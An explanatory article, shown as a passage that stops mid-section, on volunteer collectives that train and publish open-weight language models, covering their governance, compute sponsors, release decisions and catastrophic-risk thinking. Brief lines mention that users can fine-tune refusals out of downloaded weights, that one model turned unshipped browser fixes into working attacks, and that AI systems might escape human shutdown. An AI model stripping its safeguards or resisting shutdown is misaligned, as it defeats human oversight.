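# Volunteer groups that train and publish open language models: how they are run, why they publish, and how they judge catastrophic risk

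## Open weights and the volunteer groups that publish them

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are available for anyone to download and run. Companies publish most such models, but since 2020 groups of mostly unpaid contributors have also trained and published them. The two best documented are EleutherAI and the BigScience Workshop. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. BigScience was a research collaboration that ran in 2021 and 2022 and produced BLOOM, a multilingual model. Its host was Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing models.

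EleutherAI's members discussed the dangers of advanced AI from the beginning, but they still published their models. The volunteer groups are an unusual case in AI policy because people with no product to sell, and often no employer to answer to, have had to decide whether to release model weights that nobody can recall.

### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. During training, the program predicts the next token at each point in a passage. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident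 mistake produces a high score. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. After some hundreds of billions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to generate text that passes for human writing.

Training a language model produces a file of weights. EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 40 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The file does nothing by itself, but the code to run it is free, so anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model.

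Pre-training is the first, long pass over a huge body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to the resulting model, using far less new data. BigCode, a collaboration that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow set up in 2022 to build models that write computer code, used both. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group first trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion weights, on one trillion tokens. This took 320,256 hours of processor time, or about 26 days on 512 high-end graphics processors. The group then trained that model on another 35 billion tokens of code in the programming language Python to produce StarCoder.

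A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, the first step took about 9 × 10²² operations and the second about 3 × 10²¹. The second was therefore about 3.5 per cent of the first, or less than a day's work on the same machine. Even so, 35 billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. Hobbyists often use only a few million and finish overnight on one rented computer.

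Pre-training takes a lot of people's time as well as processor time. ServiceNow's staff spent months collecting 92 terabytes of raw files before BigCode opened to the public. EleutherAI's volunteers had to wait out a global chip shortage before starting GPT-NeoX-20B, then needed two weeks to get an unfamiliar network running properly. According to EleutherAI's history of the period, their run crashed more than once because they kept forgetting to clear the disk that held the saved copies. Pre-training also requires someone to control a very large machine for weeks and keep it running. Fine-tuning doesn't, so a group that publishes weights has already done most of the computing and labor for everyone who later adapts them.

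### What changes when the weights are out

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the company can log their requests, refuse some of them, ban an account, or withdraw the model altogether. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was in that position with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days in the autumn of 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that Moonshot had begun selling access on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Once the weights came out, on the promised day, Moonshot could no longer switch the model off for everybody, because it controlled only its own copy.

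A group cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because other people have copies. EleutherAI says its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times. BigCode let programmers ask for their code to be removed from its training dataset, and 44 people had done so by the time it prepared the data for StarCoder. Such requests work for the next version of a dataset, but models already trained on the data are harder to change. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical problem, and even a perfect method would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

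Users can also change the models they download. If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Users can sometimes add abilities without retraining, by combining models. In July 2021 OpenAI published a set of image generators, and by EleutherAI's account it did so only because they could draw nothing outside the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later a programmer known as RiversHaveWings had combined them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, to draw pictures from written descriptions. No resulting harm has been recorded. But OpenAI had judged the release by what its models could do alone, and that kind of judgement no longer holds once someone finds another model that extends their abilities.

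The publisher also receives no logs when people run the model on their own machines, so it hears about misuse when everyone else does, if at all. This independence from the publisher is a large part of the appeal for hospitals with confidential records and for researchers who want an experiment to give the same result next year, and it also suits criminals.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Most complaints about language models concern everyday harms, such as biased answers, spam, copied prose, leaked personal details and faulty code. BigCode's organisers named the consent of programmers, privacy and software security as their concerns, which are mainly of this everyday kind. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control, for instance through a model that talks someone through making a pathogen, or through AI systems that people can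 no longer shut down. A society can count the damage from everyday harms and adjust, so people can learn from a bad release before the next one. A catastrophe may leave no chance to do so, which is why the impossibility of recalling a released model matters most for catastrophic risk.

The line between everyday crime and catastrophic misuse is not clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser. A thief could use that skill for everyday crime, but using it against a power grid might be catastrophic.

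Volunteer groups have focused on different kinds of harm. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, wrote that BigScience and LAION, a German non-profit known for its image datasets, gave little or no attention to existential risk, while EleutherAI had considered it since its founding. They belonged to EleutherAI and may have been biased about other groups, though BigCode's list of concerns fits their description well enough.

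### Open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can use a model's downloadable weights to learn what it does, but much less about why. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, distinguishes models released as weights alone from those released with training data and code as well. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are in the first group. The models he counts as fully open include BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia suite and the Olmo family, which he helped build. He treats openness as a spectrum and places the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, is less accepting of partial openness. He compares an open-weight model to a program that comes as an executable file, which runs but which no open-source developer would call open.

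The term "fully open" has no settled meaning. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software analysts, uses it for any model under a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, even if the training data is secret. By that definition BLOOM is not fully open, because BigScience chose a responsible-use licence, which lets anyone use the model but forbids the uses it lists. Lambert's sense is better for judging risk because it depends on what outsiders can find out. For example, researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data, which they could not have done with the weights alone, and showed that reworded copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

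Few publishers of open models release everything used to make them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Recht knows of only two initiatives committed to opening everything, Marin and Ai2. That count is probably a little low, since the introduction to Mozilla's report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

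### Four tests for a volunteer collective

Companies also use the word "community". Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, list EleutherAI, Masakhane and Cohere for AI as non-profit collectives, although Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company that sells language models. Four questions distinguish the groups better than the label does: who does the work, who may join, who owns the compute (the processing used in training), and who can order a release.

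The first two determine whether a group is a volunteer collective, which requires that unpaid people who chose to take part do a substantial share of the work of building a model. The other two show how far such a group can act without anyone's permission. Nearly all collectives borrow their machines and so depend on a sponsor, an organisation that gives them computing, money or paid staff.

| Group | Who does the work | Who may join | Whose compute | Who can order a release |
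|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2020–22 | Volunteers | Anyone | Donors' | Whoever runs the project |
| EleutherAI since 2023 | Staff, with some volunteers | Anyone may enter the server | Donors' and grant-givers' | The institute's leaders |
| BigScience | Mostly volunteers | Researchers who register | The French state's | No formal body; Hugging Face in a pinch |
| BigCode | Volunteers and staff | Professional researchers | Its two lead companies' | A committee the two companies lead |
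| Aya (many languages) | Volunteers on data, staff on training | Anyone | Cohere arranges it | Cohere |
| Masakhane (African languages) | Mostly volunteers | Anyone | Members' own and free cloud services | Each project's members |
| SpeakLeash (Polish) | Mostly volunteers | Anyone | A Polish academic centre's | SpeakLeash's leaders |
| Marin | University researchers and outsiders | Anyone may propose an experiment | Google's | The core team |
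| Nous Research | Employees | By hiring | The company's | Management |
| Ai2 | Employees | By hiring | The institute's | Management |

EleutherAI in its first two and a half years was the most purely volunteer of these groups. Phang and colleagues describe an organisation that consisted entirely of its Discord server, with no formal membership and no pay. Anyone could belong by saying they did. Someone with an idea recruited others in a channel, ran small experiments, and asked for a share of the common processors once the project had taken shape. The processors were lent or donated, mainly by the cloud company CoreWeave and a Google programme for researchers. Shivanshu Purohit, later the group's chief engineer, told The NonProfit Times that they had been "just a Discord community using free computational resources". Nobody had a manager's authority to order a release or any other work. Volunteers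 left when they lost interest, and by the spring of 2022 so many had gone to paid jobs that those who remained wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

The group responded by becoming an employer. In March 2023 EleutherAI announced a non-profit research institute with three named leaders and a board, and said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. In late 2026 it has 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Another of its pages, *Building the Global Research Community*, reports more than 150 community researchers, so the number of volunteers depends on how regularly someone must contribute to be counted. The server is still public, and the group still makes no sharp distinction there between employees and everyone else, though it asks newcomers who want to learn the basics mostly to watch. The institute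 is now a borderline case on the first test and has changed outright on the fourth, since it has an executive director and heads of computing, interpretability and policy.

BigScience passes the first test more clearly than the second. Over 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the published results for 365 of them. These contributors did much of their talking as guests on Hugging Face's internal chat system, which Phang and colleagues describe as invite-only and consider a real difference from EleutherAI. Most of the 24 people who answered a closing survey said that nobody was paying them specifically for the work. The sample is small, but their answers are consistent with the fact that BigScience never became a legal entity and had no means of paying anyone. Many participants presumably drew a salary elsewhere. The project used Jean Zay,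 a public computer that belonged to the French research system. When the need for consensus conflicted with a deadline, Hugging Face assigned its own people to the problem, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without them.

BigCode's sponsors moved from a background role to a leading one. The project had 675 participants in May 2023, and applicants needed professional research experience. The two companies supplied the equivalent of six full-time employees, and the organisers estimate that volunteers contributed at least as many hours. If so, volunteers did at least half the work, enough for BigCode to count as a volunteer collective. But the companies owned both clusters and provided both chairs of the steering committee, so volunteers who objected to a release could only argue or leave.

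Aya takes that division of labour further. Cohere's research arm invited speakers of many languages to write and correct examples, and around 3,000 people in over a hundred countries took part. Staff researchers then used this data to fine-tune mT5, a multilingual model that Google had already published. The volunteers produced data that nobody could have bought ready-made, but they neither pre-trained a model nor controlled one. Aya's data is therefore a collective's work, but its weights are the product of a company project.

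Masakhane and SpeakLeash are closer to EleutherAI's early form, on a smaller scale. Masakhane is a network of researchers and speakers who build language technology for African languages, and most of its output has been datasets, translation systems and adaptations of existing models. SpeakLeash began in Poland in 2022 as an effort to gather a terabyte of Polish text. It built its Bielik models with Cyfronet, an academic computing centre in Kraków, by taking weights published by the French company Mistral and training them further on Polish. Both groups wanted models that work in languages the big developers served badly, rather than models to match the largest in the world, and starting from published weights was cheaper than training from scratch.

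Marin began at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, so its core is academic rather than volunteer. Like the collectives, it works in the open. It runs its experiments as public entries on the code-sharing site GitHub, holds a contest for faster training methods, and lets outsiders submit data. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) presents the project, which used Google's machines, as a test of whether a small team with open tools can train a serious model. Unless outsiders turn out to do a large share of the building, Marin is a university laboratory that accepts outside contributions.

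Nous Research is no longer a volunteer group. It grew out of an open-source community formed in 2022 and became a company in 2023, according to a Chinese-language report by 茄子 (2026), *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*. By October 2026 it had a chief executive and had raised $90 million to sell its software agent to businesses, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*. Several of its best-known models are fine-tuned versions of other developers' weights, and the largest is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page. The company still publishes weights, but its investors now have a financial interest in what it publishes and when.

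Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that hires its researchers, fails the first two tests but releases more than most collectives do. With its fully open models it publishes the data, the code, the evaluations and the intermediate versions saved during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) defends this with an argument that any volunteer group might use, that understanding of AI should not be "locked up in a few hands". A group can therefore publish its models without working in public, as Moonshot does when it develops models in private and releases the weights. Phang and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, when they separated EleutherAI's habit of publishing models from its habit of working in public, which in its early days included letting strangers watch the training run.

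### The field at the end of 2026

Companies now publish the strongest open-weight models, and many of those companies are Chinese. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Recht wrote in October that every competitive open-weight model was Chinese. The United States has had one since 1 December, when Amazon released the weights of Ergo, though Ergo trails the leading Chinese model.

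Commercial motives explain much of this. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing weights solves this kind of problem, since other firms can then run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone.

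The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Ergo, another open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

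Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. An undated forum study, *How far behind are open models?*, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. The difference matters because public questions can end up in training data and inflate the scores of models that have seen them. The measures also differ on the trend. The forum study finds that the gap was narrowest around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while Raschka puts R1 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1, released half a year earlier, only 71. Three months is therefore a fair figure for headline scores but probably too short for tests that are harder to game.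 All of these measures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is longer still.

None of the volunteer groups is near the front of this race. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, it was the largest freely downloadable language model. By the end of that year it was tied with two others for sixth, and EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for access to large models and that it could turn to studying them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), 140 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B and nearly 90 times as many as Marin's 32-billion-weight model. Size is a crude measure, and small models have improved a great deal. Marin's first release, in May 2025, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests, though Meta's model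 was by then ten months old. Recht, who wants a broad coalition to pool idle processors and build a fully open model, thinks that willing people are plentiful and that compute is the hard part. He imagines matching Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

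## Who decides inside a group

Volunteers can leave if they dislike a decision, and few volunteer groups have a constitution that obliges them to accept it. Someone still has to start projects, allocate computing time, choose the training data and upload the finished weights. EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode gave these powers to different people. In all three, fewer people held them than the long participant lists suggest, mainly because few people controlled the computers.

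| Power | EleutherAI, 2022 | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a project | Anyone on the server | Any participant could propose a working group | Any participant, if the steering committee agreed |
| Allocate compute | Members asked for a share of a common pool | Hugging Face, within the rules of a public supercomputer | The two sponsoring companies |
| Set rules on data | Whoever built the dataset | Working groups, subject to a veto | The project's leaders, though programmers could withdraw their own code |
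| Approve a release | Whoever ran the project | A working group drafted the terms; Hugging Face had the last word | The steering committee |

### EleutherAI in 2022

Members of EleutherAI did not need anyone's permission to pursue a project idea. Phang and colleagues write that these ideas usually came from new papers, new findings or questions left over from earlier projects. A promising project might get its own channel on the Discord server, which also kept visitors informed.

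Everyone on the server could read every channel except a few private ones for administrators and moderators. Nearly all discussion was in writing, so a newcomer could search the history to see how a project had developed. Phang and colleagues recall people with little computer science and no research experience who were leading projects or doing core work within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they were describing their own group, but Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, heard something similar from the leaders of BigScience and two other volunteer projects. A person who kept working on one piece of a project could end up as its owner without being appointed.

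Phang and colleagues do not say who granted requests for the shared processors, or what happened when two projects wanted the same machines. Presumably the few long-standing members who dealt with the donors made these decisions.

Phang and colleagues also don't mention any body that set rules on data or approved releases. EleutherAI's members built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, to train their models. It was a project like the others, so the people building it probably decided what went in. The group gave "serious consideration" to publishing its major models, but it had no formal approval step. The people running a project had the weights and could upload them.

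Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this way of working had drawbacks. Volunteers who had been keen at the start drifted away, delivered work late or never delivered it. Without a manager to reassign their tasks, either someone else on the project picked up the work or the project slowed down. Phang and colleagues thought EleutherAI would have to find ways to reward good work if it was to last.

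Outsiders also took ideas. A laboratory with more processors could read about a half-finished experiment on the server, complete it sooner and publish it without mentioning EleutherAI. Members tried to protect their claims by describing unpublished findings on the group's blog, and once by citing a member's tweets in a paper, but this did not always work. Although credit was their main reward, they accepted the losses because they thought they gained more from working in public.

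The most important weakness for catastrophic risk is that nobody could vet the group's discussions before strangers read them, whereas a group can hold back a model while it considers the dangers. Phang and colleagues concede that they could not examine everyday discussion as carefully as major releases. They relied on community norms instead, even though they believed the research might bear on catastrophic or existential risks. Norms may be enough among a few dozen regulars who know one another, but they are a weaker safeguard on a server that anyone can join, because a newcomer may post something harmful before learning them.

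### Staff and volunteers at EleutherAI

The arrangement changed once EleutherAI had employees. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers from fourteen open-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. The developer from EleutherAI described two ways of making decisions there.

Staff control the two most widely used pieces of software: GPT-NeoX, a library for training models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs standard tests on them. According to the interviewee, dozens of outside users rely on GPT-NeoX in their working systems, and thousands rely on the Harness. A volunteer's well-meant change could break all of those systems at once. Staff therefore listen to suggestions but make the final decision, partly to keep the design consistent. Few outsiders contribute to GPT-NeoX anyway, because the work takes rare skills.

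For other work, EleutherAI still runs much as it did in 2022. Members set up their own projects in their own channels. When someone proposes work that the staff like but have no time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it, so a volunteer can lead an official project. The interviewee regarded forms of governance as tools and saw no reason to use the same one for every job.

This division of authority is sensible because it gives staff control where a mistake would affect the most people. By the same reasoning, releasing weights should also need central approval, since a group cannot recall a model the way programmers can repair a faulty library the next day.

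SpeakLeash, the Polish group behind the Bielik models, has a similar division for a different reason. Its interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that few people in Poland had the expertise to train a model and that involving 300 people in training would be inefficient. The founders make the critical decisions about training. About 100 of the some 3,500 members on the group's server are active, and they build tools for collecting data and judging its quality. The community has also supplied more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic text.

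### BigScience on paper

BigScience needed written rules early because it was using a public machine. The project started after GENCI, the French agency that built the Jean Zay supercomputer, awarded it computing time, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the group's model. BigScience's published charter listed Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face as general chair. He had developed the idea for the project with one official from GENCI and another from IDRIS, the centre that operates Jean Zay.

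The charter set up several committees. Everyone who had joined by then, around 260 people, belonged to the Scientific Steering Committee. It could propose directions and give advice, but its advice was not binding. The Organisation Committee, which consisted of the working groups, made the decisions. Each group had at least one chair and worked on one part of the problem, such as finding text, choosing the model's design or measuring its biases.

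Only the Public Infrastructure Steering Committee, made up of people with a stake in the Jean Zay supercomputer, had a formal veto. Its job was to see that the project followed the machine's rules and benefited the researchers it served. By a two-thirds vote, the committee could veto the Organisation Committee's decisions about how the project used the computer and what data passed through it. A little over a third of the members could therefore block a veto. The power covered what went into the model, but it is less clear whether it covered the release of the finished weights, since publishing them doesn't require a supercomputer. Akiki and colleagues, who helped run BigScience and later reviewed it, do not mention the committee ever using its veto.

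BigScience participants could start a working group by copying a template at the end of a shared document and filling in the group's scope. They did not have to offer to run it. The ten groups first proposed grew to thirty, and some were only distantly related to the main model, such as those on historical texts and on proving mathematical theorems. A proposal to study text that mixes languages, as many speakers of Hindi and English do, had no members listed in the document.

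The organisers chose chairs more carefully. Candidates nominated themselves, the existing chairs had a say, and the group organising the workshop voted when a decision was needed. Wolf could ask people not to take the post, or to step down, if they were not putting in enough work. The instructions included an advance apology for "a certain degree of arbitrariness" in the process.

Chairs also had to produce a bare-bones version of the work themselves if nobody else in their group was active, which addressed the problem EleutherAI had with drifting volunteers. For the groups assembling the dataset, that could mean falling back on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A group could have three or four chairs, so the work did not have to depend on one person's enthusiasm.

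BigScience gave more thought to rules on data than to almost anything else. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), the group responsible for those rules proposed an international organisation in which people with rights in a text, or an interest in how others used it, would share decisions about it. To find out what such a body should value, the group read through the project's working documents, where privacy, inclusion and the rights of authors came up repeatedly. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia worried that fully open data could let others exploit their communities' work, so the proposal includes a right to share in the benefits. The group also warned that whoever writes the rules first tends to protect their own interests.

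The timetable limited how far BigScience could follow its own advice. Akiki and colleagues explain that a project should ideally settle how it will govern data, then look for sources, then prepare the text and analyse it. But BigScience had the supercomputer for a fixed period, so the training text had to be ready by a set date. The groups worked in parallel as much as they could, so some were gathering data while others were still working out the rules for it.

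### BigScience in practice

BigScience tried to decide by consensus. Before making a decision, the organisers were supposed to address the concerns of everyone it directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise. Chairs held a joint call about every two weeks to keep one another informed. Most discussion was in writing to suit people in different time zones, but the organisers found they still needed live meetings for subtle points.

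Linåker and colleagues found that decision-making power stayed concentrated at Hugging Face. Between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. They do not name the officer, who was presumably Wolf. The charter's description of the committees gives nobody the final say, and it describes the general chair as one of the project's early driving forces rather than as a judge of disputes.

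The membership list of BigScience's engineering group includes Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, one of the people responsible for the computer, so volunteers in that group were at least in the same discussions as him. Hugging Face's monopoly was probably limited to formally arranging access. That still mattered a great deal, because a volunteer could help plan the training run without being able to start it. The group's own description said that joining did not bring direct access to the computer, because France strictly limited who could use it.

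Hugging Face's employees also kept the project running day to day. Ding and colleagues call the hired members a core engine that managed money, logistics and infrastructure during working hours. Two employees, one of them part-time, served as programme managers, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects pay for programme managers early.

None of these accounts describes the chief scientific officer overruling a working group, so it is hard to know how often the final say made a difference. Wolf co-wrote the organisers' review, and one of Linåker's three co-authors worked at Hugging Face. They would probably have wanted the project to look more collective than it was, which makes their account of how much power the company had more believable.

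### BigCode's committee and its programmers

BigCode began as an idea of Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, who discussed it with Wolf. ServiceNow and Hugging Face then set out their authority as sponsors in a signed agreement, which fixed the scope of the work and the terms on which they would bring in other researchers. Hughes and colleagues describe a steering committee led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face. The other six members of the original core team also came from the two companies.

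Participants made most technical decisions in working groups and smaller task forces. If they could not agree, the working group's leader organised a discussion. The steering committee broke ties only as a last resort. Someone whose interests no group covered could propose and lead a new one if the committee approved. By May 2023 the project's chat system had channels for 25 task forces, so approval cannot have been very hard to get.

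The companies kept control of the computing. In September 2022 they announced that they would train the large model on ServiceNow's machines, but they trained it on a Hugging Face cluster instead. Hughes and colleagues do not explain the change or describe any procedure that would have let volunteers influence it.

BigCode was most unusual in giving programmers outside the project some control over its training data. It trained its models on The Stack, a dataset of code from GitHub. The organisers first limited the dataset to code under permissive open-source licences, which let other people reuse it freely. They preferred licences that did not require credit to the original programmer, because a language model cannot reliably identify whose code it is reproducing. But many people had chosen those licences before anyone trained such models, so the organisers also built a tool called Am I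 in The Stack. Programmers could look up their GitHub username and, if their code was in the dataset, ask for its removal in two clicks. Software checked that the request came from the owner's account, and BigCode left the code out of the next version. In the terms of use, BigCode told people who had already downloaded The Stack to replace their copies with the latest usable version.

The opt-out let programmers withdraw their own code from future datasets but gave them no say over anything else in the model. Because the licences allowed copying, copies of a project might also remain in other people's GitHub accounts after its author had opted out. Some of those who opted out thought BigCode should have asked before including their code, or that it was unfair to use the code without paying.

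The small number of early requests, 44, is hard to interpret because most programmers may have been content or may never have heard of the tool. BigCode's researchers held interviews and workshops with 50 people and found mostly neutral or positive views, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But the researchers recruited them through a research institute, a handbook project for open science, an Open Data Day event and a Mozilla festival, which tend to attract people who already like sharing, so programmers in general are probably less enthusiastic. Still, outsiders could change BigCode's data without having to persuade anyone.

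### Speed and the case for committees

The interviewee from EleutherAI criticized BigScience's methods, telling Linåker and colleagues that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus" and that BigScience had taken a lot of work and time. The interviewee argued that when dozens of people have to follow a decision, they need a compromise they can live with, and a committee that seeks real agreement will take far longer to reach one. EleutherAI members had taken part in BigScience themselves. Stella Biderman and Leo Gao, for example, are listed in several of its working groups.

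The dates alone do not prove the criticism right, because the projects differed in model size and preparation. BigScience took about fourteen months from its launch in May 2021 to release BLOOM. BigCode took a little over seven months from its announcement to release StarCoder. EleutherAI took nineteen months from its founding to release GPT-NeoX-20B, though it released smaller models along the way. BLOOM has 176 billion weights, about nine times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B and eleven times as many as StarCoder. BigCode also had a head start because ServiceNow had already spent months collecting data. EleutherAI was faster at small experiments, which a member could begin as soon as the idea came up.

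BigScience's participants provide better evidence for the interviewee's view. In the closing survey that Akiki and colleagues report, most suggestions for next time were for more steering, a chance to join earlier and more funding. Respondents rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. The survey was small, but the complaint is plausible, because thirty groups whose tasks depend on one another need somebody who can settle matters between them.

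Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a few modelling groups, the engineers and an existing web dataset could have produced a multilingual model with significantly fewer people. But they also wanted lawyers, linguists, social scientists and speakers of many languages to influence the model before training, when their objections could still change something. One such objection was the warning about exploitative open data, which a small team of engineers might easily have missed. The organisers contrast this approach with a habit they call "train first, ask questions later". Almost 70 per cent of survey respondents said they would join a follow-up project, and none refused outright, although people who had a bad time were perhaps less likely to reply.

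BigScience participants worked on an ethical charter for months through meetings and written comments. Discussing its values stirred up strong feelings. Many others in the project never found time to take part, so the organisers finally sent everyone the latest version as a questionnaire. This left less room for argument but reached people who had not joined the discussions.

The interviewee's criticism is strongest for the training run. Choosing a model's design is a technical decision with a deadline, and small experiments can show whether the choice was good, so one competent person can make it. Choosing whose writing to use, or on what terms to publish, affects people outside the group, and hearing from them may be worth a few months' delay.

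Linåker and colleagues' findings across the fourteen projects fit this view. They borrow two terms from the programmer Eric Raymond, who called software built in private by a small team a cathedral, and software that anyone can help build a bazaar. Their interviews showed more variation between the stages of each project than between projects. Small teams with scarce skills and access to machines trained the models, and much larger crowds tested and adapted them after release. Even a group that is sincere about openness may have very few people making decisions while it trains a model.

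### Newcomers and accountability

BigScience's published conditions limited participation to people from research organisations and those with professional expertise in the project's social aspects. Ding and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that it was open to any interested participant. BigScience warned that it was not a good place to learn about AI or find a mentor, and pointed hobbyists towards separate public events. BigCode had a similar rule, though it invited outside experts to join particular discussions. In 2022, EleutherAI was far easier to join than either project.

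A group that anyone can join still mostly attracts people who already know about it. BigScience's organisers began with 200 to 300 personal invitations before a public call attracted about 1,000 participants. One organiser told Linåker and colleagues about looking for missing regions, such as South America, and writing to suitable people there. The organisers also approached libraries, advocacy groups and universities while the project's goals were still open to change. A sociolinguist or a national librarian was more likely to hear about the project that way than by finding a Discord server used mainly by programmers.

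Joining a group did not guarantee influence. At BigScience everyone started as an adviser, who did little more than read a newsletter every two weeks and send comments. Ding and colleagues report that community leaders considered it normal and harmless for members to watch silently. People who joined late were bewildered by the number of groups and channels, and some had missed the stage when their skills would have been useful. At EleutherAI projects could start at any time, so a latecomer could begin a new one.

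BigCode was the easiest of the three to hold to account. An outsider with a complaint could find the names of the people in charge, a published description of how they made decisions and a contact address. BigScience opened its working documents to everyone and named its chairs, but the company officer with the final say held that power outside the published committee structure. In 2022, EleutherAI left an unusually full record of its members' discussions, but nobody had a formal duty to answer for what they did.

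### Who could have stopped a release

All three groups had largely decided to publish their models before the models existed. EleutherAI's founders set out to make a public version of GPT-3. *BLOOM* describes the public release of a language model as BigScience's goal. Before inviting any volunteers, BigCode's two sponsors had agreed to release models. Anyone who objected that a particular model was dangerous would have been arguing against the reason most of the others had joined.

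BigScience left the most room to decide against full openness. Its early instructions to working groups said the model might be fully open or might be available to researchers through a login, and left the choice to the responsible part of the Organisation Committee. A working group with four chairs, including Wolf, prepared the model's sharing policy. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) explains the result as an attempt to let many kinds of people use BLOOM while acknowledging its limits and potential harms. BigScience published the model with a responsible-use licence, tests of its biases and a document describing suitable and unsuitable uses. The paper's five authors all worked at Hugging Face, and they do not say who gave the final approval.

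At BigCode, the steering committee set the goals for publication, so it could have delayed or withheld StarCoder. That would have meant asking the two companies to abandon a central purpose of their agreement. At EleutherAI in 2022, members who opposed a release could argue against it in a public channel, but no rule required the project's leaders to wait for them.

Developers interviewed more recently also don't seem to have focused on the danger of a release when they thought about governance. Linåker and colleagues note that, apart from copyright and data licensing, safety and responsible practice were largely missing from their interviews, and they call the absence striking. Their questions were about collaboration, motives and governance, which may explain part of it. But a power to hold back a dangerous model is part of governance, so the developers had an opportunity to mention one.

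## Who supplies the computing and the money

Almost no volunteer has the hundreds of processors that pre-training a large model takes, so a sponsor can prevent a release long before anyone debates it by not lending the machines. Volunteers are easier to find than processors. When EleutherAI ran a summer research programme with no budget in August 2025, the organisers expected about 100 applications and got more than 500. They accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active when it ended, EleutherAI reported the following May. The volunteers worked on small projects, such as a program that continues a piano piece.

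### What CoreWeave asked for

On 2 January 2021, the day after EleutherAI published its paper on the Pile, Stella Biderman announced on the group's Discord server a deal with CoreWeave in which neither side paid the other. EleutherAI reprinted her message in a history of its first year. CoreWeave would supply the graphics processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", distil the model and publish the weights for anyone to use. Distilling means training a smaller model, which costs less to run, to imitate a larger one.

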